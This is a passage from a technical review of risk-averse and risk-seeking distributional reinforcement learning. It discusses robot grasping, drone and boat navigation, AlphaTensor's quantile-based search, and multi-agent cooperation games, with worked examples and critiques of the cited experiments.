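On the real robots, Wang(−0.75) made about 12 more successful grasps in 210 than neutral choice, which is weak evidence by itself. But all three averse rules beat the neutral one in both tests, and the seeking rule did worse than neutral in both. The averse robots also repositioned the gripper and moved objects away from the corners of the bin, and the CVaR(0.4) robot deliberately dropped badly held objects to try again. The seeking robot often hit the bin and the objects hard. It broke four gripper fingers, while the three averse policies together broke one. Bodnar and colleagues caution that these counts are too small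 to be statistically significant.

Too much caution also caused problems here. With risk-averse policies, the real robots often kept adjusting their position around a paper cup sleeve without ever trying to grasp it. In simulation, CVaR(0.25) eventually reached a 93.3% success rate, but the rate fluctuated during training because the agent tended towards stopping immediately.

This follows from the reward, which is 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, minus 0.01 for each time step. If more than a quarter of attempts fail, the worst quarter contains only failures, so under CVaR(0.25) trying scores slightly below 0, while stopping immediately scores 0. An agent that is still learning to grasp therefore has no reason to try, and would do so only when acting at random. With CVaR(0.4), trying can score above 0 once the success rate exceeds 60%, compared with 75% for CVaR(0.25).

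### A level drawn for each episode

Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, wanted one network whose caution they could adjust at run time. Their simulated car crosses or merges at intersections where parked vehicles and other obstacles block the view. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the other side and −1 for choosing an action that a separate safety layer has to override. The researchers drew α uniformly from 0 to 1 for each training episode and later tested ten values of α on 30 scenarios.

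Higher levels made the car faster but less comfortable, as intended. With accurate sensors, the car crossed in 9.8 seconds on average at the fastest level and 11.7 at the most comfortable. Interference, a measure of how harsh the emergency manoeuvres were, was 25.0 at the fastest level and 10.0 at the most comfortable. Under a hand-written rule, the car crossed in 7.7 seconds, with interference of 83.6. Under DQN, which learns only mean values, it took 20 seconds, with interference of 10.8.

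These results show that the level controls driving style, but they can't show whether caution prevents crashes, because the safety layer ruled out collisions for every policy. The neutral DQN agent was slower than IQN at either of these levels, so the choice of learning method affected caution more than the choice of level did. Kamran and colleagues picked the two levels after seeing the results, which makes the IQN figures look somewhat better than they would with a level fixed in advance.

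A network can also receive the risk setting as an input. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) used this approach for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. During training, they drew a new value for the Wang rule's parameter with each walking command. At deployment, an operator sets the parameter as part of the command.

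On a simulated course, the robot walked slowly under the risk-averse setting and descended steep stairs safely every time, but it did not try to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into an 85-centimetre pit. Under the risk-seeking setting, it attempted every obstacle and usually got over the barrier, but it fell on the stairs in most attempts and often crashed in the pit. Neither setting suits the whole course, which is an argument for letting the operator switch between them. Schneider and colleagues trained only one network per method for their numerical comparison of risk settings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

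Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of training with PAIQN's in their second task, flying a simulated drone indoors. They trained IQN with a level drawn for each episode and tested both methods in 300 rooms with up to 11 obstacles.

| Method and choice at deployment | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 40.2% | 23.7% |
| IQN, [0, 0.5], its best fixed range | 70.2% | 6.2% |
| PAIQN, [0, 1], its best fixed range | 84.0% | 7.5% |
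| PAIQN, worst-case weights | 84.3% | 7.0% |

With the drone, PAIQN did better than IQN because it finished more flights in time, not because it avoided more obstacles. About 24% of IQN's flights ended with neither success nor a collision, compared with 9% for PAIQN with worst-case weights. So the paper's general claim that the method reduces collisions holds for the boat but mostly not for the drone.

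Each network did best with the fixed range that matched its training. IQN trained with levels that averaged 0.5, and it did best at 0.5. PAIQN's training ends near neutral, and it did best with the full range. Among the fixed ranges, the full range was also best for the neutrally trained boat.

### Levels that change on the way

A fixed risk level may be too cautious in open space and too bold near obstacles. In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) therefore let a 27.5-gram drone, which detects obstacles with four lasers that reach 4 metres, adjust its level in flight. They trained an IQN agent in simulation with a random level for each episode, then added a rule that lowers the level when the lower half of the return distribution spreads out.

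The rule measures this spread, V, as the average squared distance between the lower half of the quantiles and the median. Liu and colleagues present the update as a forecast that responds to each change in V. But the successive changes add up to the difference between the current spread and the initial one, V₀, so with their settings the rule simplifies to

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(V − V₀ − c))

where the constant c sets the starting level. If c = 4, the drone starts at 0.98, drops to 0.55 when V has risen by 4, and approaches 0.1 as V rises further. The path that V took in between makes no difference.

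The rule can fail when a crash is more likely than not. Suppose a flight ends in either a crash worth −25 or a success worth 50, ignoring time. With a 40% chance of a crash, the median is 50 and V is large. With a 60% chance, the median and all the quantiles below it are −25, so V is 0 and the drone would take more risk than it did at 40%.

In simulation with 12 obstacles, the adaptive rule did better overall than any fixed level:

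| Level | Success | Collisions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 11.8 |

Each row covers 100 rooms, so the adaptive drone succeeded in only three more flights than the drone with the best fixed level. In 15 real flights per agent, the neutral drone crashed five times, while the adaptive drone and the one fixed at 0.1 never crashed. The adaptive drone was also about 2 to 4 seconds faster on average than the one fixed at 0.1 in each of the three courses. All the agents got stuck in front of a U-shaped obstacle, a shape they had probably rarely encountered in training.

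Zhang and colleagues' tests do not confirm the advantage of adapting the level. With IQN on the indoor task, the same rule succeeded in 68.7% of flights, compared with 70.2% for the best fixed level. On the boat in the hard setting, its success rate was 65.3%, compared with 73.3% for the full range. Another rule, which lowers the level as the nearest obstacle gets closer, had a success rate of 74.0% in that boat setting but only 63.3% indoors. Adapting may still be useful when no trial runs are possible, because a designer would not know the best fixed level in advance.

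Where trial runs are possible, the agent can choose among separately trained policies. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) trains one walking policy for each of several CVaR levels. On new terrain, the robot tries the policies in turn. It then repeatedly runs the policy with the highest sum of average return and a bonus that shrinks as that policy is used more. The robot settles on the best policy within two minutes, but it can change its CVaR level only between runs. Because it compares policies by their mean return on the new terrain, it settles on a cautious policy only if that policy has the highest mean return there.

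### Why caution can raise an average

If an agent sees the full state and knows each action's mean return under the best risk-neutral policy, it earns the highest mean discounted return by choosing the action with the highest mean. Risk-averse choice can improve a reported average only if the agent doesn't see the full state or know these means, if the average is of something other than discounted return, or if the test conditions differ from those in training.

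Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk-averse agents in Atari games may benefit from staying alive longer, which often leads to higher scores. But a risk-neutral agent's estimates, if correct, already include the points that a longer life would earn. The explanation therefore holds only if the risk-neutral agent undervalues survival, because of estimation errors or discounting. It also doesn't explain why CVaR(0.1) did worse in *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*, where the game also ends when the player runs out of lives.

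Discounting could explain part of the gain in grasping. The robots learned with γ = 0.9, but Bodnar and colleagues measured success regardless of how long the robot took. Suppose a robot can grasp now with an 80% chance of success, or spend one step adjusting its gripper and then grasp with an 88% chance. The extra step carries a penalty of 0.01 and reduces the value of success from 1 to 0.9. The expected return is therefore 0.8 for grasping now and 0.782 for adjusting first, so a robot that maximizes expected return grasps now, even though adjusting first would succeed more often.

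| Choice | Mean discounted return | CVaR at 0.4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp now | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Adjust first | 0.78 | 0.62 | 88% |

The risk-neutral robot grasps immediately and has a lower success rate, although its estimates are correct. The risk-averse robot adjusts before grasping, which matches the repositioning the researchers saw.

The nano drone's returns show a similar effect. With six obstacles, the average reported return rose from 23.4 with the full range to 33.5 at α = 0.1, although flights took 12.5 seconds instead of 7.9. The drone acts ten times a second and discounts with γ = 0.99, so a goal reward of 50 is worth about 23 at the start of the faster flight and 14 at the start of the slower one. Maximising discounted return can therefore favour faster flights, even if they crash more often. The reported averages are too high to be discounted, so they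 favour the slower flights more than discounted returns would.

Risk aversion may also help when conditions change. A policy with a high CVaR has some protection if bad outcomes become more common, because CVaR is the lowest mean return over a set of altered probabilities. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) trains a robot on the lowest quantiles of its return to help it cope with pushes, uncertain loads and sudden changes in terrain.

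Zeng and Dixit's results fit this explanation. Their policies maximise the mean return while keeping the CVaR above a minimum. In the training environment, these policies performed about as well as PPO, a standard method that ignores risk. Across eight simulated environments with altered dynamics, contacts, sensor noise or terrain, their mean and tail performance was nearly twice PPO's. Zeng and Dixit use CVaR only as a constraint because two methods that maximised it gave high returns little weight, and so learned less from successful runs.

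### Why caution can cause collisions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the boat's failures at [0, 0.25] to overemphasizing the worst outcomes and losing information from the other quantiles. This likely leads to collisions by making the boat hesitate. In the easy setting, the few IQN runs that succeeded with this range took 83 seconds on average, compared with 35 for the full range. The few successful PAIQN runs took 146 seconds, compared with 34.

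Hesitation can be dangerous. Suppose a boat can cross a channel now, which returns −20 with probability 0.2 and 20 otherwise, or wait one step, with a 0.5% risk of drifting onto a rock for −20. With neutral training and γ = 0.9, the estimate for waiting is calculated as if the boat will cross at the next step. The average over the worst quarter of returns is −12 for crossing and −11.4 for waiting, so a boat that chooses by this average waits. At the next step it faces the same choice and waits again. After 500 steps, the probability that it has hit the rock is 92%, compared with a 20% risk if it had crossed at once.

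Training with the narrow range would not solve this problem. The agent would learn that it keeps waiting, but discounting gives distant collisions almost no weight, so waiting forever scores about −3.8. This choice is right for the agent's objective, but not for a designer who counts collisions. A time penalty, a higher γ or a direct limit on the probability of a collision would bring the agent's objective closer to the designer's.

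This may also explain why the range [0, 0.25] helped the nano drone but not the boat. A slow drone in still air mostly risks running out of time, which happened in about 24% of its flights with 12 obstacles at α = 0.1. A slow boat, however, keeps drifting with the currents. The two agents also trained differently, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

Errors in the low quantiles probably contribute too, since a narrow range relies on the outcomes the agent has seen least often. PAIQN's varied early training may have improved those estimates, which would fit its success at [0, 0.5], where IQN failed in almost half of the easy runs. But better estimates should also have helped at [0, 0.25], where PAIQN did even worse than IQN.

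## Risk-seeking ranges and exploration

A designer may have two reasons to make an agent choose actions by averaging only the top of the return distribution. One is to pursue the best possible outcome for its own sake, even if many other results are poor. The other is exploration, since an agent that tries actions that might prove good can discover things a cautious agent never would. Early in training, both aims often lead to the same actions, but they lead to different ones once the agent knows what its options are worth.

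### A slot machine with known payouts

Suppose a slot machine costs 1 per play and pays 10 with probability 0.08, and the agent knows this exactly. A play returns 9 or −1, with a mean of −0.2, so a neutral agent walks away. Over the range [0.75, 1], however, a play scores

(0.08 × 9 + 0.17 × −1) / 0.25 = 2.2

The risk-seeking agent values the gamble above the 0 it would score by walking away, so it plays every time, losing 0.2 per play on average. It already knows the odds, so it learns nothing from playing, and an agent that gambled only to learn would stop.

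An agent that uses a risk-seeking range can also miss a chance to learn. Exploration should favor actions the agent knows little about, but an upper range favors actions whose estimated returns are widely spread. Suppose a second machine returns 1 on every play, but the agent's network wrongly estimates the return as −1 at every quantile fraction. The machine then scores −1 under every range, so the agent never tries it, although a single play would reveal the mistake.

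### Searching for one best solution

Seeking the best outcome for its own sake makes sense when the agent can try many times and keep its best result. One example is AlphaTensor, described in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022). It searches for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The search is a single-player game that starts from a three-dimensional array of numbers representing the task. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and gives a reward of −1. The game is won when only zeros remain, so the return of a won game is minus the number of multiplications.

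AlphaTensor's network predicts eight quantiles of the return, at fractions 1/16, 3/16 and so on up to 15/16. The quantile loss trains all eight, but the search estimates a position's value by averaging only the "quantiles over 75%". In Fawzi and colleagues' pseudocode, these are the top three outputs, the lowest of which is at 0.6875, slightly below 0.75.

They say they made this choice because the game is deterministic and they mainly want the best sequence of moves. The same moves always produce the same algorithm, so one success is enough, and a failed game only uses up computing time.

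For example, suppose one line of play always leads to 49 multiplications, and another leads to 47 with probability 0.2 and 55 otherwise. The second line averages 53.4, so a risk-neutral search chooses the first. A search that uses the upper range chooses the second, because the best quarter of its outcomes averages 48.6. In 20 independent attempts at the second line, the chance of finding 47 at least once is about 99%.

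The right degree of risk-seeking depends on the number of attempts. If the designer keeps the best of N independent results, the expected value of that result is

∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

This is the risk-seeking power rule from an earlier section, with k = N. It puts 44% of the weight on the best quarter of returns for two attempts and 90% for eight. A fixed range of [0.75, 1] can therefore be too cautious for a long search. If the chance of 47 were only 0.05, the best quarter would average 53.4, and using this range would mean choosing the certain 49, even though 100 attempts would find the 47 with over 99% probability.

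A designer who cares only about the single best return also avoids the main problem with choosing actions one step at a time. In a deterministic game, the best total from a position is the largest sum, over the available moves, of the move's reward and the best total from the next position. Choosing the move with the largest sum at each step therefore gives the highest total for the whole game.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, compared with 49 for the method known since 1969. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. The system also learned from 5 million artificial examples and played each game in a randomly chosen coordinate system, so these results don't show how much the upper range contributed.

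### Fading bonuses and random criteria

When the goal is exploration, the agent needs to know where its estimates are poor. The spread of a network's quantiles is an unreliable guide because, as Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, point out, it mixes chance with ignorance. They examine DLTV, a 2019 method that scores an action by

mean + c√(log t / t) · σ₊

where t is the number of steps so far, c is a constant and σ₊ measures how far the upper half of the quantiles lies above the median. The bonus fades over time, so the agent eventually becomes neutral.

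The agent may favor a risky action for a long time. Action B, which returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, has a σ₊ of 5. With c = 10, the agent prefers B to a guaranteed return of 6 until about step 25,000, long after it could have learned B's odds, and until then it collects most of its data from B. Cho and colleagues call this a one-sided tendency on risk.

Their own method, perturbed quantile regression, creates a new risk criterion for each choice by giving the quantiles random weights. It picks the action with the highest weighted average and trains on that action's unweighted return distribution. Some weights favour B and others favour the certain 6, so the agent gathers data on both. If its estimates are correct, the agent never picks an action that always returns 3 when another always returns 4, whereas an agent that explores by picking actions uniformly at random would keep trying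 the first.

The random weights must approach equality for the agent to end up neutral. Suppose they change the mean of any action by at most Δ. The chosen action's true mean is then at most 2Δ below the best one. Each update therefore adds an error of at most 2γΔ to the estimated means, while shrinking the existing error by a factor of γ. With a constant Δ, the error may settle as high as

2γΔ / (1 − γ)

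which is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1. If Δ shrinks to 0, the error disappears. Cho and colleagues prove convergence to the risk-neutral optimum under a condition on how Δ shrinks, even though their operator is not a contraction.

The method reportedly outperformed other distributional algorithms on 55 Atari games. By contrast, a fixed risk-seeking rule never beat risk-neutral choice in the six-game Atari test described in the previous section.

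### Why a team may need optimism

Agents that learn together have another reason to be optimistic, which the stag hunt illustrates. In this standard game, two agents decide at the same time whether to cooperate. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023) uses a version in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate. An agent that cooperates alone gets −10, and an agent that refuses gets 1 whatever the other does.

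If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating returns 12p − 10 on average. The choice then depends on the range:

| Range | Cooperates if p is above |
|---|---|
| [0.75, 1] | 23% |
| [0, 1] | 92% |
| [0, 0.25] | 98% |

If both agents start by choosing at random, p is 50%. Neutral agents learn to refuse, and each then has a good reason to keep refusing. Risk-seeking agents learn to cooperate, and once they do so reliably, they can switch to the full range and keep cooperating. But if they switch to the averse range while each still picks a random action 5% of the time, each sees its partner refuse in 2.5% of rounds, which is enough to make an averse agent stop cooperating.

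Liu and Fang also consider agents that start with random probabilities of cooperating and adjust them gradually to increase their mean payoff. Their formula gives a 1 in 144 chance of reaching joint cooperation in this game. The formula covers only cases where both agents start above 92%, but a pair can also succeed if one starts slightly below that level and the other starts far enough above it. The exact chance for small, equal adjustments is 1 in 72, still very low.

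Lyu and Amato call the same problem *shadowed equilibria*, meaning joint policies that improve only if all agents change at once. Random exploration makes the problem worse in larger teams. If each of five agents picks a random action 10% of the time, at least one does so in 41% of steps, and the others may be punished for good actions.

An agent that sees only its own actions cannot distinguish a teammate's mistakes from chance. The mistakes fill the low quantiles of its returns, while the upper quantiles show the returns possible when the teammate acts well. The mistakes become rarer as the teammate learns, so it is reasonable to ignore them for a while. But the upper quantiles also include luck from the environment, which remains after the teammate has learned.

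Lyu and Amato therefore let the upper range widen during training. They call this injecting "hope instead of optimism", because the range affects only how the agents choose actions, not their estimates. In their main test, the lower end of the range equals the probability of a random action, so both fall together. They suggest moving the lower end from 0.9 to 0.4 instead. This schedule never becomes risk-neutral, because it ends with the average of the best 60% of returns, which gives B a score of 8.3. Both schedules assume the range in the paper's text, which differs from its printed formula.

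Lyu and Amato tested the idea on a 4 × 4 grid where two agents must reach a moving target at the same time and 30% of moves go astray. Across 20 random seeds, the widening range and a fading Wang rule both helped the agents reach the best joint policy sooner. Agents with a fixed upper range remained vulnerable to chance, so Lyu and Amato advise reducing the distortion or turning it off later in training.

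*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes the link between optimism and risk. It derives a policy-gradient theorem for optimistic objectives and reports better coordination than risk-neutral methods achieve.

### Sliding ranges in StarCraft battles

Oh and colleagues tested a sliding range on a larger scale, with teams of agents that control units in StarCraft battles. Each agent starts with the range [0.75, 1]. The lower end falls steadily to 0, which gives the full range. For a risk-averse policy, the upper end then falls to 0.25. In the earlier three-action example, an agent on this schedule would start with C, the long shot, switch to B when the lower end reached 0.6, and switch to A, the certain return, when the upper end fell below 5/6. The schedule therefore makes the agent try different kinds of action even if its estimates stay the same.

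They tried schedules of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 steps, at most 0.6% of the 8 million training steps. The table shows the final share of battles won on eight maps, averaged over five runs.

| Map | Neutral | Slide to neutral | Averse | Slide to averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 95.1% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| 3s5z | 82.2% | 84.9% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| 5m vs 6m | 60.7% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 79.2% |
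| 3s vs 5z | 42.2% | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| corridor | 53.3% | 66.2% | 12.2% | 32.0% |
| 6h vs 8z | 23.5% | 34.0% | 8.4% | 12.4% |
| MMM2 | 4.4% | 51.8% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% | 8.6% |

The sliding range had a higher win rate in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The exceptions were 2s3z and 3s5z vs 3s6z with a risk-neutral final range, and 3s vs 5z with a risk-averse one, where the teams won no games with or without the sliding range. About half of the total improvement came from one map, MMM2.

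A permanently risk-seeking policy worked on none of the maps, and Oh and colleagues left its results out of the paper. On 6h vs 8z, risk-seeking agents moved around more and attacked less than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that moving earns no immediate reward but helps units survive, which keeps a high return possible. Risk-averse agents fired the most, which may explain why they never won on 3s vs 5z, where units have to retreat while shooting.

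The evidence for the schedule has weaknesses. Five runs are few for results that vary this much, and the shaded bands in the learning curves show only 75% confidence intervals. Trying three schedule lengths may also have given the sliding range more chances to do well than the fixed ranges had. On 3s5z, the one map for which Oh and colleagues show the effect of length, longer schedules did worse.

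It is also unclear how such a short phase could have such a large effect. The agents still pick some actions at random, typically most of them at the start, so the upper range determines only part of their early behaviour. Oh and colleagues argue that early experience with different risk levels helps the agents explore. That could explain why win rates tended to improve more on maps where they were low, although they hardly improved on 3s5z vs 3s6z.

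Optimistic choices by individual agents may also not add up to an optimistic choice for the team. DMIX, the algorithm Oh and colleagues use, ensures that the agents' separate choices maximise the team's mean return. Shen and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee does not generally hold for risk measures.

For example, suppose the team's return is the sum of two agents' returns. Each agent can take a certain 6 or a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, and the two gambles never succeed together. Over the range [0.75, 1], each agent's gamble scores 10, so both agents gamble. The team then scores 10 over the same range, but it would score 12 if both agents took the certain 6 and 16 if only one gambled.

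A follow-up, *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, 2023), gradually widens the range from the upper quantiles to the full distribution and keeps all agents at the same risk level, so that they are optimistic together. This matters in the stag hunt, where an agent that cooperates before its partner does gets −10. But a shared risk level does not solve the problem with the two gambles, because both agents already use the same range there.

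### A bonus for self-interested agents

In a general-sum game, each agent has its own rewards, and one agent's gain need not be another's loss. Liu and Fang add two fading bonuses to the mean return in such games. One is the average of the quantiles under a risk-seeking Wang weighting, and the other is DLTV's σ₊. The bonuses affect only the choice of action, so they don't distort the training targets. The agents also learn to predict each other's actions.

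Liu and Fang tested the method with five random seeds on ten-round versions of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Refusing gives 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so in a single round the quantile function for refusing is higher at every fraction and no sampling range favours cooperation. Cooperation can be worthwhile only when the game is repeated, because the partner can then respond to earlier moves.

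Of the methods tested, only Liu and Fang's reached stable cooperation in both games. An IQN agent that drew its action fractions from a risk-seeking Wang distribution failed in both. Liu and Fang suspect that an explicit bonus encourages cooperation more effectively than changing how the agent draws fractions. The comparison can't confirm this, because their method also includes the second bonus and the predictions of the partner's actions.

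In tests on two grid games, removing the Wang bonus slowed learning and worsened the results, and replacing it with an upper-tail mean also lowered performance. In one of the games, two agents can catch a monster together but suffer if they meet it alone. IQN with risk-seeking draws did better there than the other existing methods, with one or two joint catches per episode.

Agents that learn to cooperate through optimism can do badly when their partner does not cooperate. In the stag hunt, agents trained without the prediction task kept cooperating with an opponent that did not, and lost 10 in each of the ten rounds, for a return of −100. Agents trained with the task changed their behaviour after seeing the opponent's moves and averaged 0.65.

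### Optimism from disagreement between critics

An agent can separate exploration from its risk attitude by measuring its ignorance directly. McCarthy and colleagues do this in ORAC, the method that found the safe path through the guarded maze more often than an existing risk-averse method. ORAC trains several critics from different random weights. Their estimates differ where data are scarce, and ORAC uses these differences to estimate both reward and cost optimistically.

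For reward, the agent averages two critics' estimates and adds a multiple of their standard deviation. For cost, it subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each quantile and then averages the upper quantiles, which represent the worst costs. The agent thus remains averse to known risks of high cost, but assumes lower costs when its estimates are uncertain.

In the maze, the long path costs 4 and the limit is 5. If two critics estimate this path's cost as 4 and 8 at every quantile, their average is 6. This is over the limit, so an ordinary risk-averse agent avoids the path and never corrects the estimate. The standard deviation of the estimates is 2. In this task, McCarthy and colleagues subtract a bonus of twice that amount, which gives an optimistic cost of 2 and makes the agent more likely to try the path. The bonus disappears as both estimates approach the true cost of 4. For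 the slot machine with known payouts, accurate critics would give the same estimates from the start, so there would be no bonus.

ORAC also did better over ten training runs in a simulated building with random power cuts, earning an average reward of −1,299 compared with −1,418 for the existing method. Their costs in the worst 5% of episodes were almost the same (703 and 700), and both were below the limit of 720. In two robot navigation tasks, the differences were smaller and less consistent. ORAC aims to produce a policy that is safe at deployment, but its optimism about costs may lead it to break the limit during training.

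Pessimism can also help exploration. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) reports that moderately pessimistic risk profiles improved exploration in six simulated safety tasks. Without cost limits, these profiles reduced costs while increasing total reward. In this method, the risk profile determines how much each experience counts when the agent updates its policy. A pessimistic profile gives more weight to situations in which the agent does badly, so the agent keeps working on its weaknesses. In contrast, a low sampling range at decision time steers the agent away from actions with bad outcomes, so it can learn less about them.
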